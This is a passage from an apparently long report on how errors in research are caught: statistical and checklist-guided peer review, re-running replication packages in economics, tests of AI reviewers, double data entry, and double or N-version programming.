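The statistical reviewer also checks whether the authors have switched their primary outcome, the main measure they said in advance they would use to judge the treatment. Authors who change it after seeing the results can choose one that makes the treatment look good. To detect a switch, the reviewer has to compare the manuscript with the trial's entry in a public register.

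Chauvin and colleagues compared the beginners' answers with the reports from the journals' own referees, combining the reports for each manuscript (which had 2.5 referees on average). Pairs of experienced researchers decided which topics were really incomplete and which outcomes the authors had switched.

| | Beginners with COBPeer | Usual referees |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: detection rate | 86% | 20% |
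| Incomplete reporting: false alarm rate | 39% | 23% |
| Switched outcomes: detection rate | 61% (22 of 36) | 11% (4 of 36) |
| Switched outcomes: false alarm rate | 23% (19 of 83) | 2% (2 of 83) |

The beginners found far more of the faults than the usual referees did, but they also raised more false alarms. Across all nine checks, 41% of the beginners' flags were false. For the usual referees, the figure was 62% because they found so few real faults.

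The usual referees raised concerns about 19% of the items that had a fault and 20% of those that did not, so their comments gave almost no indication of which items were incomplete. In an average manuscript, they judged 5.0 of the nine items correctly, and the beginners judged 6.4 correctly. A reviewer who never flagged anything would have judged 5.5 correctly.

This comparison puts the usual referees at a disadvantage, because nobody had told them to look for these particular faults and they also had to assess the rest of the paper. The beginners had only one task and knew they were taking part in a study. The experienced researchers called a topic incomplete only if the gap would hinder someone trying to include the trial in a systematic review, so some of the referees' "false alarms" may have been reasonable requests for more detail.

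The tool also worked much better on some topics than on others. The beginners flagged 89% of the manuscripts with incomplete trial registration details and wrongly flagged only 5% of the rest. For side effects, they flagged 97% of the incomplete manuscripts but also 92% of the complete ones, so a flag was little evidence that anything was missing.

The results suggest that clear instructions can matter more than experience, as they did when Porter and Votta gave software inspectors a set procedure. They may also help explain why the checklist at *Medicina Clínica* failed. Referees there could ignore the checklist, whereas COBPeer required an answer on every point. But Chauvin and colleagues measured what reviewers noticed, while Cobo and colleagues assessed the revised papers, so the two results are not directly comparable.

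### Advice that authors don't follow

A fault that a reviewer notices may still appear in print. In *Reminding Peer Reviewers to Comment on Reporting Items*, presented at a 2025 congress on peer review, Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues traced how this happens, using reviewers' reports on 533 manuscripts from two trials. Journals in those trials had reminded some reviewers to check ten important reporting items, but the reminders had not improved the published articles.

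Referees who received reminders asked for clarification on 21.1% of the ten items, compared with 13.1% for referees who did not. These percentages include items the authors had reported properly, so they are not detection rates. But the difference of 8 percentage points fell to 4.2 among manuscripts that the journals later published, and to 2.6 when Ramirez and colleagues counted only requests that the authors had carried out. In the published articles, authors had adequately dealt with about 55% of the items that referees had criticised.

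If authors dealt with COBPeer's correct flags at the same rate, beginners would have detected 86% of reporting faults, but only 47% would have been both detected and corrected. For the usual referees, the figures would be 20% detected and 11% both detected and corrected.

In their 2011 trial, Cobo and colleagues found that authors followed the usual referees' suggestions more closely than those based on reporting guidelines. Some of the guideline-based requests may have come too late, since authors cannot report a sample size calculation they never made.

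Hardwicke and Goodman describe a study of a leading emergency medicine journal in which many errors flagged by statistical reviewers remained in the published articles. Some authors said they had fixed errors when they had not, and others ignored or disputed the comments. In some cases the journal never passed the comments on. No editor followed up on these cases, and the journal later changed its procedures. One remedy is to send the revised manuscript back to the statistical reviewer, which 72% of the journals that regularly use statistical review say they always or usually do.

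### Whether more journals should use specialists

The case for specialist review is reasonably good. Regular referees pay less attention to methods, and the two trials that added a statistical reviewer at *Medicina Clínica* show a benefit when pooled, though an extra reviewer of any kind might have helped. The time needed per paper is also modest. The statistician in the 2011 trial averaged 28 minutes reading a manuscript and 41 minutes writing the review. At that rate, reviewing the 126 manuscripts considered that year would take about 145 hours, or around four working weeks.

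But like other referees, a statistical reviewer who has only the manuscript cannot check the data or the code. The reviewer can see that the authors used a test for separate groups on measurements of the same patients before and after treatment, but not that a line of code dropped every patient whose age was missing, unless the patient numbers in the paper fail to add up. Automatic checks of p-values have the same limitation.

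Medical journals also face a shortage of statistical reviewers, according to Bennett and colleagues. The Brazilian magazine Pesquisa FAPESP describes a survey of medical editors in which 89.6% of those whose journals carried out statistical reviews had trouble recruiting people with the right experience. Statisticians are in demand and often review outside their own academic field, so many expect payment. But in Hardwicke and Goodman's survey, only 55% of the journals that regularly used statistical reviewers paid them.

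Chauvin and colleagues propose that beginners check the reporting first, so that senior referees can concentrate on what needs their expertise. But COBPeer's false alarm rates are high enough that an editor would have to sort through the flags before sending them to authors. Otherwise, authors would spend much of their time answering complaints about things they had already reported.

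## Coding errors found when published analyses are re-run

Some journals now require authors to publish their data and code in a replication package, which lets other researchers re-run the analysis and look for mistakes that a manuscript doesn't reveal. Researchers who did this for 110 papers in economics and political science found coding errors in about a quarter of them.

### What re-running the code can show

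A replication package normally holds data files, the scripts that process them and a README that explains how to run them. The simplest check is to run the scripts and compare the output with the numbers in the paper. The paper is computationally reproducible if they match. A mismatch may mean that the authors copied a number wrongly, left out a file or changed the code after writing the paper.

Reproducing a paper's results by re-running its code doesn't show that the code is right, because each run repeats any coding error, such as the one in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. To find such an error, someone has to read the code and compare it with the method in the paper, or write new code for the same analysis and see whether the results agree.

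Outsiders' checks also depend on how much the authors share. Researchers usually start with raw data, such as survey answers or patent records, and clean them by merging files, removing duplicates and defining variables. Many publish only the cleaned data and the code for the final analysis, so nobody else can check the cleaning.

### Errors in 110 published papers

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) examined 79 economics papers and 31 political science papers that 12 leading journals published in 2022 and 2023. The Institute for Replication, a group that checks published social science, recruited most of the examining teams through one-day events called replication games. Teams averaged about three members, roughly half of them graduate students. Most kept working after the event, and the average team spent 13 days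 on its paper.

Brodeur and colleagues found that teams re-running published analyses could reproduce the results in 85% of cases. In the rest, some code or data was missing, or the code failed or gave different results. Wrong file paths and missing software did not count as failures, because the teams could fix these themselves.

Teams found coding errors, beyond such minor inconveniences, in about 25% of the papers. This figure is rounded, as the rates were 26% in economics and 16% in political science, or about 23% combined. The code defined variables wrongly, used the wrong sample or estimated a different model from the one in the paper. In the most serious cases, a dataset contained many duplicated observations, or the main treatment variable was mislabeled for many or all observations. Other errors did not affect a paper's conclusions, so 25% is not the share of papers that reached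 a wrong answer.

These are errors in the strict sense, because the original authors accepted them. The institute sent each team's report to the original authors, and about 94% of those it contacted replied. According to the supplement to Brodeur and colleagues' paper, the two sides had no remaining disputes over whether there were coding errors, although they sometimes disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Most remaining disputes were about the teams' alternative analyses, which tested other reasonable methods.

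The true share of papers with errors is probably higher. The teams will have missed some errors, and only about 30% of the papers came with both raw data and cleaning code. For most of the others, the teams could not check how the authors had prepared the data.

The papers are also not representative. Journals without a data policy would have had few packages to check, and some journals that have a policy don't enforce it. Brodeur looked at 75 articles from 2022 in the *Journal of Development Economics*, which requires authors to share their data. Only 14 linked to a replication package, while another 13 relied on confidential data. Most of the 12 journals in the main study employ a data editor, who enforces the policy and re-runs the code of accepted papers. The 85% is therefore probably higher than the rate for social science as a whole.

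It is harder to say whether the sample makes coding errors look more or less common than they are. Authors who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully. Most teams chose a paper from a shortlist of about five, and 25% said the time needed to reproduce it influenced their choice, which may have favoured simpler papers. Only 3.6% chose a paper because they doubted its main results, so such choices do not explain the error rate.

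Some teams also rewrote an analysis, usually in different software. Of 23 attempts, 10 gave identical results, 10 had minor differences and 3 had major ones. Another team ran the original code in a newer version of R, a statistical programming language, and about half of the paper's main claims no longer held. R had changed how it generates random numbers, and the results depended on which numbers it drew. A data editor who ran the code in the original version of R would not have noticed the problem.

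### Three papers whose errors surfaced later

Like the famous spreadsheet failures, individual corrections can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show what kinds of mistakes get past reviewers and how people eventually find them.

*The Many Misspellings of Albuquerque* (2025) re-examines a 2022 paper by Christensen and Timmins on housing discrimination. Their model gave each city its own baseline, using a column of city names that contained spelling mistakes and inconsistent capital letters. The software treats each spelling as a different city, so one city could have several baselines. The code also set the variable marking people "of color" to zero for people recorded as "other", the same value it gave people recorded as white. Neither error would stop the code from running, but correcting either one changes the size or statistical significance of several major results.

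The second case concerns technology clusters, which are cities with many inventors in the same field. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, used records on 109,846 inventors and concluded that inventors who move to a larger cluster produce more and better patents. The economist Michael Wiebe later found ten problems in the paper and describes them in *Moretti replication published in AER*.

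Inventors in large clusters patent more, but other factors, such as local subsidies, could increase both cluster size and patenting. Moretti tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, a quantity that should affect cluster size without being related to local conditions. He based it on changes in the number of inventors working in other cities for firms in the same field. The code calculated each change by subtracting one row of data from the next, but did not first sort the rows by city. In an invented example, if a row with 500 inventors for Boston came just before one with 80 for Denver, the code would record a fall of 420 even though neither city's number had changed. Wiebe sorted the rows correctly and found no significant effect of cluster size on patenting.

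Moretti's other main test followed inventors before and after they moved. Wiebe argues that the model did not use the moves, and a model that did use them also gave no significant effect. The correlation between cluster size and patenting remains, but it may not be causal.

Another problem reversed a finding about patent quality. The paper describes its quality measure as the logarithm of citations, but the code first added 0.00001 to every value because the logarithm of zero is undefined. On the log scale, this puts zero citations 11.5 units below one citation, while one citation is 4.6 units below a hundred. The result therefore depends mostly on whether patents have any citations at all. When Wiebe added 1 instead, a standard alternative, larger clusters had lower-quality patents.

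Not all the errors favoured Moretti's conclusion. The code was meant to fill gaps of up to two years in inventors' records, but it filled only the second year of two-year gaps. Correcting this increased the estimated effect of cluster size.

Running the code twice could have revealed one of the problems. Wiebe explains in an appendix to the published comment that the code merged files in which several rows shared the same patent number. The software, Stata, puts such rows in a random order, so each run produced a slightly different dataset. Most of the other problems are visible only to someone who reads the code and understands the method.

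Wiebe found the errors because Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that used the paper to guide its housing policy funding, hired him to extend the analysis. He emailed Moretti about the test of movers in July 2023 and received no reply, although Moretti later gave useful comments as a referee. The *American Economic Review*, which published the original paper in 2021, had accepted Wiebe's comment by March 2026. *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, praises the journal for accepting the comment and adds that this "almost never seems to happen".

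Moretti also wrote the third paper, a 2019 study, with Chang-Tai Hsieh. They estimated that relaxing land use rules in three productive American cities would increase GDP by 3.7%. In 2021 the economist Bryan Caplan pointed out arithmetic mistakes in the text, which both authors quickly acknowledged. Errors in their code came to light only when Greaney (2026), in *Housing Constraints and Spatial Misallocation*, tried to reproduce the result. Greaney found that relaxing the rules in Hsieh and Moretti's model would lower output, and traced the discrepancy to the code errors.

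Greaney also argues that the model's results depend on the unit used to count people, which should make no difference. In a version that avoids this problem, relaxing the rules raises output, but by about a hundredth as much as in the original. Hsieh disputes the critique, and *Hsieh Replies to Greaney*, a post by Caplan, reprints Hsieh's negative referee report on it. A critic can be right about a coding error and wrong about the model, because the two claims need different kinds of evidence.

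Even a published correction may have little effect on how people use a paper. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, studied replications that appeared as comments in the *American Economic Review* from 2010 to 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments and kept citing the original papers as before, even when a comment described substantial problems.

### An experiment with 103 teams

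Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, measured what share of coding errors people find when they look, which neither the 110 papers nor the individual cases show. Their experiment involved 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, at seven events between February and November 2024. Each event used papers with real coding errors that the lead researchers had already found but had not made public.

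The organisers randomly assigned participants to 103 teams, usually of three people, and randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, data or code themselves, though they could run code ChatGPT wrote.

Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few chosen results, look for coding errors, and propose and run two robustness checks (additional analyses that test whether a result holds). The researchers called an error major if it could in theory affect the claims being tested.

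| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Share of known errors found | about 22% | about 18% | about 7% |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

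The shares of known errors are calculated from two results in the paper. Teams missed 84.6% of the known errors on average. After adjustment for differences such as team size and event, the share missed was 4 percentage points higher for AI-assisted teams than for human-only teams, and 15 points higher for AI-led teams.

The AI-led teams clearly did worst. It is less certain that using ChatGPT made the AI-assisted teams worse at finding errors. They found less than half as many major errors as the human-only teams but slightly more minor ones, and the difference in the share of known errors could easily be due to chance. The number of major errors found also varied greatly among human-only teams (mean 1.70, standard deviation 2.57), so a few very successful teams may account for much of the gap. Still, the difference in major errors remained statistically significant after the adjustments,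 and there was no evidence that AI assistance helped teams find major errors.

Teams also raised an average of 0.68 false alarms and 1.9 real errors each. The AI-led teams did not raise detectably more false alarms than the others. Their main problem was missing errors.

Human-only teams found 22% of the known errors, compared with 83% for groups of three in Panko's spreadsheet experiment and 44% for teams of three checking Johnson and Tjahjono's program code. They may have found fewer because a replication package is much larger than a test spreadsheet and they had two other tasks. They also had little incentive to persist, since everyone became a co-author regardless of performance. The share of all errors that they found may be even lower than 22%, because the known errors were only those the lead researchers had found, and any the researchers missed were probably harder to find.

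This result suggests that the 25% error rate in the 110 papers could be a considerable underestimate. The teams in that project had days instead of hours, so they should have found more than 22% of the errors. But if they found an error in only half of the papers that had one, about 50% of the papers would have coding errors.

The AI-led teams did poorly because of both the technology of 2024 and the rules of the experiment. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and participants described made-up reasoning, material too long for the model to handle and long struggles to fix broken code. Its supervisors could not look at the materials to see what had gone wrong. AI agents can now open files and run code without someone passing everything through a chat window.

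### What AI reviewers found in 2026

Checking replication packages by hand is expensive. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues cite an average cost of about $365 to reproduce one economics paper, and about $750 per article for the American Economic Association's data editor. Cheaper AI reviewers would be useful even if they missed many errors, as long as most of what they reported was trustworthy.

Wiebe used the ten problems in Moretti's paper to test three AI tools before his findings were widely known. In *Can AI do replications?*, he describes giving the paper and its code to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and to Refine, a tool for improving academic papers. He then scored each tool out of ten on each problem:

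| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rows not sorted by city | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dataset changes with each run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Size categories left out of a model | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Missing years treated as consecutive | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Faulty test of inventors who move | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Faulty measure of citations | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Gaps in records only partly filled | 7 | 2 | 0 |
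| Wrong measures of cluster size and quality | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty adjustment for team size | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Misunderstood effect of changing the time period | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.8** | **5.9** | **2.3** |

All three tools found the sorting error, which referees at a leading journal had missed. None identified that the test of movers used the wrong kind of model, although they found other faults in it. The two GPT models had nearly the same average score but often caught different problems. Taking the better of their two scores on each problem gives an average of 7.2, so running both would have been worthwhile. Some of the variation is random, since GPT-5.2 had caught the missing size categories in an earlier attempt.

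The test was easier for the GPT models in one respect, because Wiebe asked them about one result at a time, while Refine had to review the whole paper. Refine is also not designed to check code. Wiebe graded the answers himself and did not test for false alarms. These do occur. A City Journal article about the test mentions that ChatGPT once wrongly told the article's author that he had made a coding error.

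A much larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), examined how often AI criticisms are correct. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' referees and from three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). The models could search the web and read the supplementary files, which included code for about three quarters of the papers.

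The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also chose the best and worst human referee for each paper:

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human referee | 79% | 36% |
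| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI models were wrong more often than the best referee, but their correct criticisms tended to matter more. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best referee, and the other two models roughly matched that referee.

These percentages don't show who found more problems, because the AI models could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human referees had no limit and averaged nearly nine. Raters judged the best referees' criticisms correct, significant and well supported 544 times, compared with 259 times for GPT-5.2's. The limit probably also raised the AI models' percentages, because a reviewer who can make only five points will leave out the weaker ones.

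The percentages are also not detection rates, because nobody knows how many problems the papers contained. Many of the criticisms were about choices or missing explanations rather than errors. The study does show that AI reviewers can add to human reviews, since 26% of their criticisms appeared in no human review and 82% of those were correct.

AI agents can also redo an analysis from a paper's description of it, without seeing the original code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested this and traced most of the agents' wrong estimates to incomplete descriptions of methods in the papers, and less often to misunderstandings by the agents. A mismatch between an agent's result and the published one is therefore a reason to check the code, but not proof that the published result is wrong.

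Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so current tools may find more, but using several models together may still help less than expected. In Kim and colleagues' study, one AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that human referees had made. Three models working independently would together have raised about 61%, but the three tested raised only 46%. Any group of reviewers would fall somewhat short, because some points are harder to spot than others. But pairs of AI reviewers also made the same criticism about six times as often as pairs of human referees did, perhaps partly because the limit of five criticisms led them all to the most obvious problems. An AI reviewer and a human made the same criticism only slightly more often than two humans did, so an editor who wants to catch different problems would do better to add one AI model to a human panel than to rely on three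 AI models.

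## Entering data twice and programming analyses twice

Inspectors, referees and statistical reviewers look for errors by reading someone else's work. Errors can also be found by having two people separately enter the same data or program the same analysis. A computer compares their results, and someone investigates every difference. Neither person has to notice the other's mistake, but the comparison misses any mistake they both make.

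### Typing the data twice

*Developing a modern data workflow for regularly updated data* describes how one research team enters data from paper sheets filled in during fieldwork. Two people type the data into separate Excel spreadsheets, which reject unknown species codes and numbers outside a set range. A script compares the two versions and lists the rows that differ. A researcher then checks those rows against the paper sheets and corrects the errors.

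Other teams type the data once and check the screen against the paper by eye. Kawado, Hinotsu and colleagues report in *A comparison of error detection rates* that staff in Japanese clinical studies often have one person read the data aloud while another compares.

Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to enter 30 data sheets each, using double entry, visual checking or single entry. The visual checkers made about 31 times as many errors as the double-entry group and did not do significantly better than the single-entry group. Because of these errors, two thirds of the visual checkers got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions assesses the same thing. Some of these values were wrong by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

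A ratio of 31 is so large partly because double entry leaves very few errors. A conference poster from the same laboratory, by Erosa, Anderson and colleagues (2012), *Visual Checking*, gives the average number of correct entries after checking, apparently out of 680:

| Method | Minutes spent checking | Entries still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Double entry | 39.5 | 0.3 |
| Reading aloud with a partner | 34.8 | 2.3 |
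| Visual checking | 28.0 | 4.9 |

Double entry took 11.5 minutes longer than visual checking and left 4.6 fewer errors, so removing each additional error took about two and a half minutes. The differences in accuracy fell just short of statistical significance until the researchers adjusted for time. The poster reports 117 participants in one place and 188 in another, so its figures are only a rough guide.

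The largest of these experiments had 412 undergraduates correct 20 data sheets that contained planted errors (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019, *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*). Double entry was again substantially more accurate than the alternatives, which this time included one person reading the data aloud without a partner. When students using double entry made mistakes, they had made the two entries match each other instead of the paper, sometimes by typing a new error. The researchers suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches.

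Double entry's main disadvantage is the time it takes. In a study of 154 students, Ibarra, Willick and colleagues (2016, *Partner Read Aloud*) found that it took 46.7 minutes on average, longer than the three other methods. Reading aloud with a partner was fastest, but the researchers counted only the student's time, not that of the staff member who did the reading. In Erosa's study, reading aloud took 34.8 minutes, or nearly 70 minutes of work counting both people, compared with 39.5 for double entry.

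Whether the extra accuracy is worth the time depends on the data. Ibarra and colleagues cite a study of fisheries records that found entry errors affected the results too little to justify double entry.

### Why people miss a wrong digit

Someone checking by eye has to read a number on paper, remember it while finding the right cell on the screen, and decide whether the two match. They nearly always do, and the visual search experiments showed that people tend to miss things that seldom occur. A wrong digit can also be harder to notice than a misspelled word, because it usually leaves a plausible value, such as an age of 43 instead of 34.

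Double entry can catch a typing error that nobody suspects. If one person types 43 and the other types 34, the computer flags the cell, and it compares the ten-thousandth cell as reliably as the first. A person still has to decide which number is right, but only for the few cells where the entries differ and at least one must be wrong.

### Error rates in clinical research

Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from papers published between 1978 and 2008:

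| Method | Share of values that were wrong | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copying information from medical records | 6.57% | 5.51% to 7.72% |
| Optical scanning of forms | 0.74% | 0.21% to 1.60% |
| Typing once | 0.29% | 0.24% to 0.35% |
| Typing twice | 0.14% | 0.08% to 0.20% |

Double entry roughly halves the error rate in these papers, a much smaller benefit than in the student experiments. But most of the papers reported the error rate in one study's data without comparing methods. The teams that typed their data once may have had easier forms, and some used software that flagged unlikely values. The papers also counted errors differently, which Garza and colleagues say can change a rate by a factor of two or more.

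The error rate for double entry is still surprisingly high. If two typists each got 0.29% of values wrong, independently, both would be wrong on the same value less than once in 100,000, but the pooled error rate for double entry is 140 in 100,000. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have another cause, such as handwriting that both typists misread, mismatches that someone resolved wrongly, or mistakes already on the form.

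Typing data twice misses most errors because they occur earlier, when staff copy values from medical records onto forms. Suppose staff copy 100,000 values this way and then type them into a database. At the pooled rates, they would make about 6,570 errors in copying and 290 in typing. Typing everything twice would remove about 150 of these 6,860 errors. Two typists who accurately enter the same wrong number will agree, so someone has to check the data against the medical records to find the rest.

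### How double programming works

Statisticians in clinical trials use the same approach for code and call it double programming. They start with a specification of how to calculate each result, based on the trial's protocol (its official plan) and a more detailed statistical analysis plan. A production programmer writes the code that will generate the official results. A validation programmer writes separate code from the same specification and raw data. A computer then compares the two outputs value by value.

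For each difference, the programmers check the specification to find out which program is wrong, or whether the specification can be read two ways. They correct the code or clarify the specification, then repeat the comparison until the outputs match. Some differences are false alarms, because two correct programs can round numbers at different points. Programmers can avoid many of these by agreeing in advance how close two numbers must be to count as equal.

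To take an invented example, suppose a trial's protocol counts patients as responding to a drug if their blood pressure falls by at least 8 points. The statistician writing the specification types 10 by mistake. The production programmer then makes a slip of her own and counts only falls of more than 10. Five patients have falls of 14, 10, 10, 8 and 3 points:

| | Rule | Patients who responded |
|---|---|---|
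| Protocol | At least 8 | 4 |
| Production program | More than 10 | 1 |
| Validation program | At least 10 | 3 |

One program reports 1 and the other reports 3. The programmers check the specification, find the mistake and correct it. Both programs now report 3, so the result passes, although the right answer is 4. A third or fourth programmer working from the same specification would also get 3.

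Double programming would probably have exposed the formula errors in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet and JPMorgan's risk model. A second programmer would be unlikely to leave out the same five countries by accident, as Reinhart and Rogoff did, or to divide by a sum instead of an average, as JPMorgan's model did. But if Reinhart and Rogoff had written a specification that left out the early postwar years for New Zealand, both programmers would have left them out.

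### What regulators require

Double programming is common, but regulators in the United States and Britain don't require it. According to a conference paper by Gupta and Sabat Stofsel (2025) and a guest column in Clinical Leader (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to validate the datasets and tables they submit but doesn't say how. Both sources argue for replacing at least some double programming, and Sabat Stofsel runs Verisian, a vendor in the field.

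Gamble, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Determining a risk-proportionate approach to the validation of statistical programming*, found no regulations or recommendations specifically on validating statistical programs. The British medicines regulator's guide lists independent programming as one of several acceptable methods. Others include reading the code while checking its output against the raw data, and reusing validated code.

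Gamble and colleagues also surveyed Britain's registered clinical trials units, and 31 of the 48 replied. Nearly all routinely validated the programs for their final analyses, but only 57% did so for interim analyses, which are done while a trial is still running. The most common method was independent programming, which 24 units used. Another 10 reviewed the code, and two had another statistician re-run it. Most of the 24 concentrated on the primary outcome.

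### How many errors double programming catches

There is very little measured evidence on how reliable independent dual programming is, though many trials rely on it. Zheng states in *Probability of Undetectable Error in Independent Dual Programming Validation for Analysis Results* that there is no research on its reliability. Companies could count the differences programmers see each time they compare outputs, but that count would not include errors that both programmers made.

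Zheng, who worked at the drug company Takeda, uses a mathematical model instead. Zheng divides a program into many small steps and assumes that the two programmers make errors independently. If only one gets a step wrong, the outputs differ and they can find the error, but if both do, Zheng assumes that the outputs match and the error goes unnoticed. With 1,000 steps and a 1% chance of error at each, the programmers would find about 20 differences and miss an average of 0.1 errors.

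The figure is so low almost entirely because of the assumption of independence. Zheng recognises that most undetected errors in practice come from how programmers understand the protocol and other documents, which is where two people are likely to make the same mistake. With Pólya's method for proofreaders, we at least know how many errors both people found, but in double programming, an error both people made produces matching results, just as correct work does.

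Zheng also argues that programmers with similar styles and knowledge will share more errors. That is plausible, but the model doesn't show it, because it can't represent two people who tend to make the same errors. It shows only that, for a given total number of errors, more go undetected when the two programmers are equally error-prone.

The closest evidence on double programming comes from the project that re-ran the analyses in 110 social science papers. Just over half of the rewritten analyses gave at least slightly different results. But the teams were checking published work, so this doesn't show how many errors double programming would catch before publication.

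### When separately written programs fail together

The best evidence on shared mistakes comes from safety engineering. In N-version programming, several teams write programs for the same task, and the system runs them all and uses the majority's answer. Engineers have used versions of this in aircraft and railway signals, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports new interest now that AI has made additional programs cheap to write. The method's benefits depend on how often the programs fail at the same time.

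Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers gave every student the same specification, improved after problems in an earlier experiment, and told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment.

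Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates. On two of those tests, eight programs failed.

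About half of the faults in the code occurred in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of two slightly different angles can be equal after rounding. More than one student forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, depending on which point is in the middle. In both cases the students had misunderstood the mathematics in the same way, and Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification for either mistake.

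Their results also show how well comparing two programs would have worked, which is closer to what happens in a clinical trial. On average, a program failed on 702 of the million tests. A second program, chosen at random, would have failed on about 13 of those same tests, over 30 times the 0.4 expected if failures were independent. Comparing the two programs' answers would still have flagged at least 98% of the first program's failures.

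Some pairs would have done much worse. One program failed on 323 tests, and a program from the other university failed on all of them too. On those tests, comparing the two could have revealed a problem only where their wrong answers differed. A trial normally has just one pair of programmers, and agreement between their outputs doesn't show whether they tend to fail on the same cases.

The 98% also comes from a task with a carefully corrected specification, so it doesn't cover errors like the mistyped 10. It is based on failed tests rather than faults in the code. An analyst usually runs a program on one dataset, and comparing outputs finds only the faults that affect that dataset. The other faults do no harm unless someone reuses the code.

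### The defenders' reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected to the experiment, as did three of his former students. About five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered these objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that a class project with casual methods and too little testing was not a proper test of N-version programming. They pointed to their own experiment, in which teams wrote six programs under stricter rules. Of the 82 faults removed before those programs were accepted, only one pair was identical. Avizienis and his colleagues conjectured that a rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults that Knight and Leveson described.

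Knight and Leveson replied that it mattered whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults differ, and that the UCLA researchers had not tested this. They added that UCLA's 64-page specification had fixed so much of the design that the six programs were nearly the same. They noted that their own programs were more reliable than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had reported failure rates.

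The critics may be right that better methods would lead to fewer shared faults. But a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, later tested 20 programs developed in much the same way as UCLA's and also found that failures were not independent. This is strong evidence that the original result was not due to careless students. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, faults in a program by someone with more than ten years of professional programming experience caused failures on the same tests as faults in a program by a student with none.

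Writing several programs can still reduce failures. Groups of three of Knight and Leveson's programs, using majority votes, failed on about 0.004% of tests, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for systems such as airliners, where critical failures must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Butler and Finelli of NASA argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at that level. Data analysts don't need anything close to that reliability. If double programming caught even 90% of coding errors, it would do much better than the people who inspected spreadsheets and code in experiments.

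### Checking only the riskiest work twice

Programming everything twice takes a lot of time, and much of a trial's output matters little. A wrong average height in a background table is unlikely to affect any patient's treatment, but an error in the main result might. Gamble and colleagues propose that trial units consider how likely an error is in each type of program, how much harm it would do and whether anyone would notice it. The units can then write the riskiest programs twice and use quicker checks for the rest. Knight and Leveson also thought that most software projects could afford to duplicate only their most critical functions.

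Researchers have used the same approach for data entry. In a study of depression after stroke, *The Stroke Outcomes Study 2 (SOS2)*, the team re-entered 10% of the data sheets and found an error rate of 9.6%. One form accounted for 80% of the errors, because interviewers had to copy its scores from a 32-page booklet onto a separate sheet, so the team then checked that form for all the remaining patients.

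Trial monitoring, in which staff compare a trial's database with patients' original records, also provides some evidence for setting priorities. *Impact of monitoring approaches on data quality in clinical trials* compared checking everything with checking that concentrated on important data. The selective approach had a slightly higher overall error rate (0.40% against 0.37%) but a lower rate in the most important data on whether treatments worked (0.15% against 0.28%). The comparison covered data and not code.

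Gamble and colleagues warn that units which program only the primary outcome and safety results twice may overlook complicated calculations elsewhere. Many results can depend on a single derived variable, such as the date each patient's illness returned. Programming that variable twice may be more useful than programming several simple tables twice, because if the dates are wrong, both versions of every table will use the same wrong dates.

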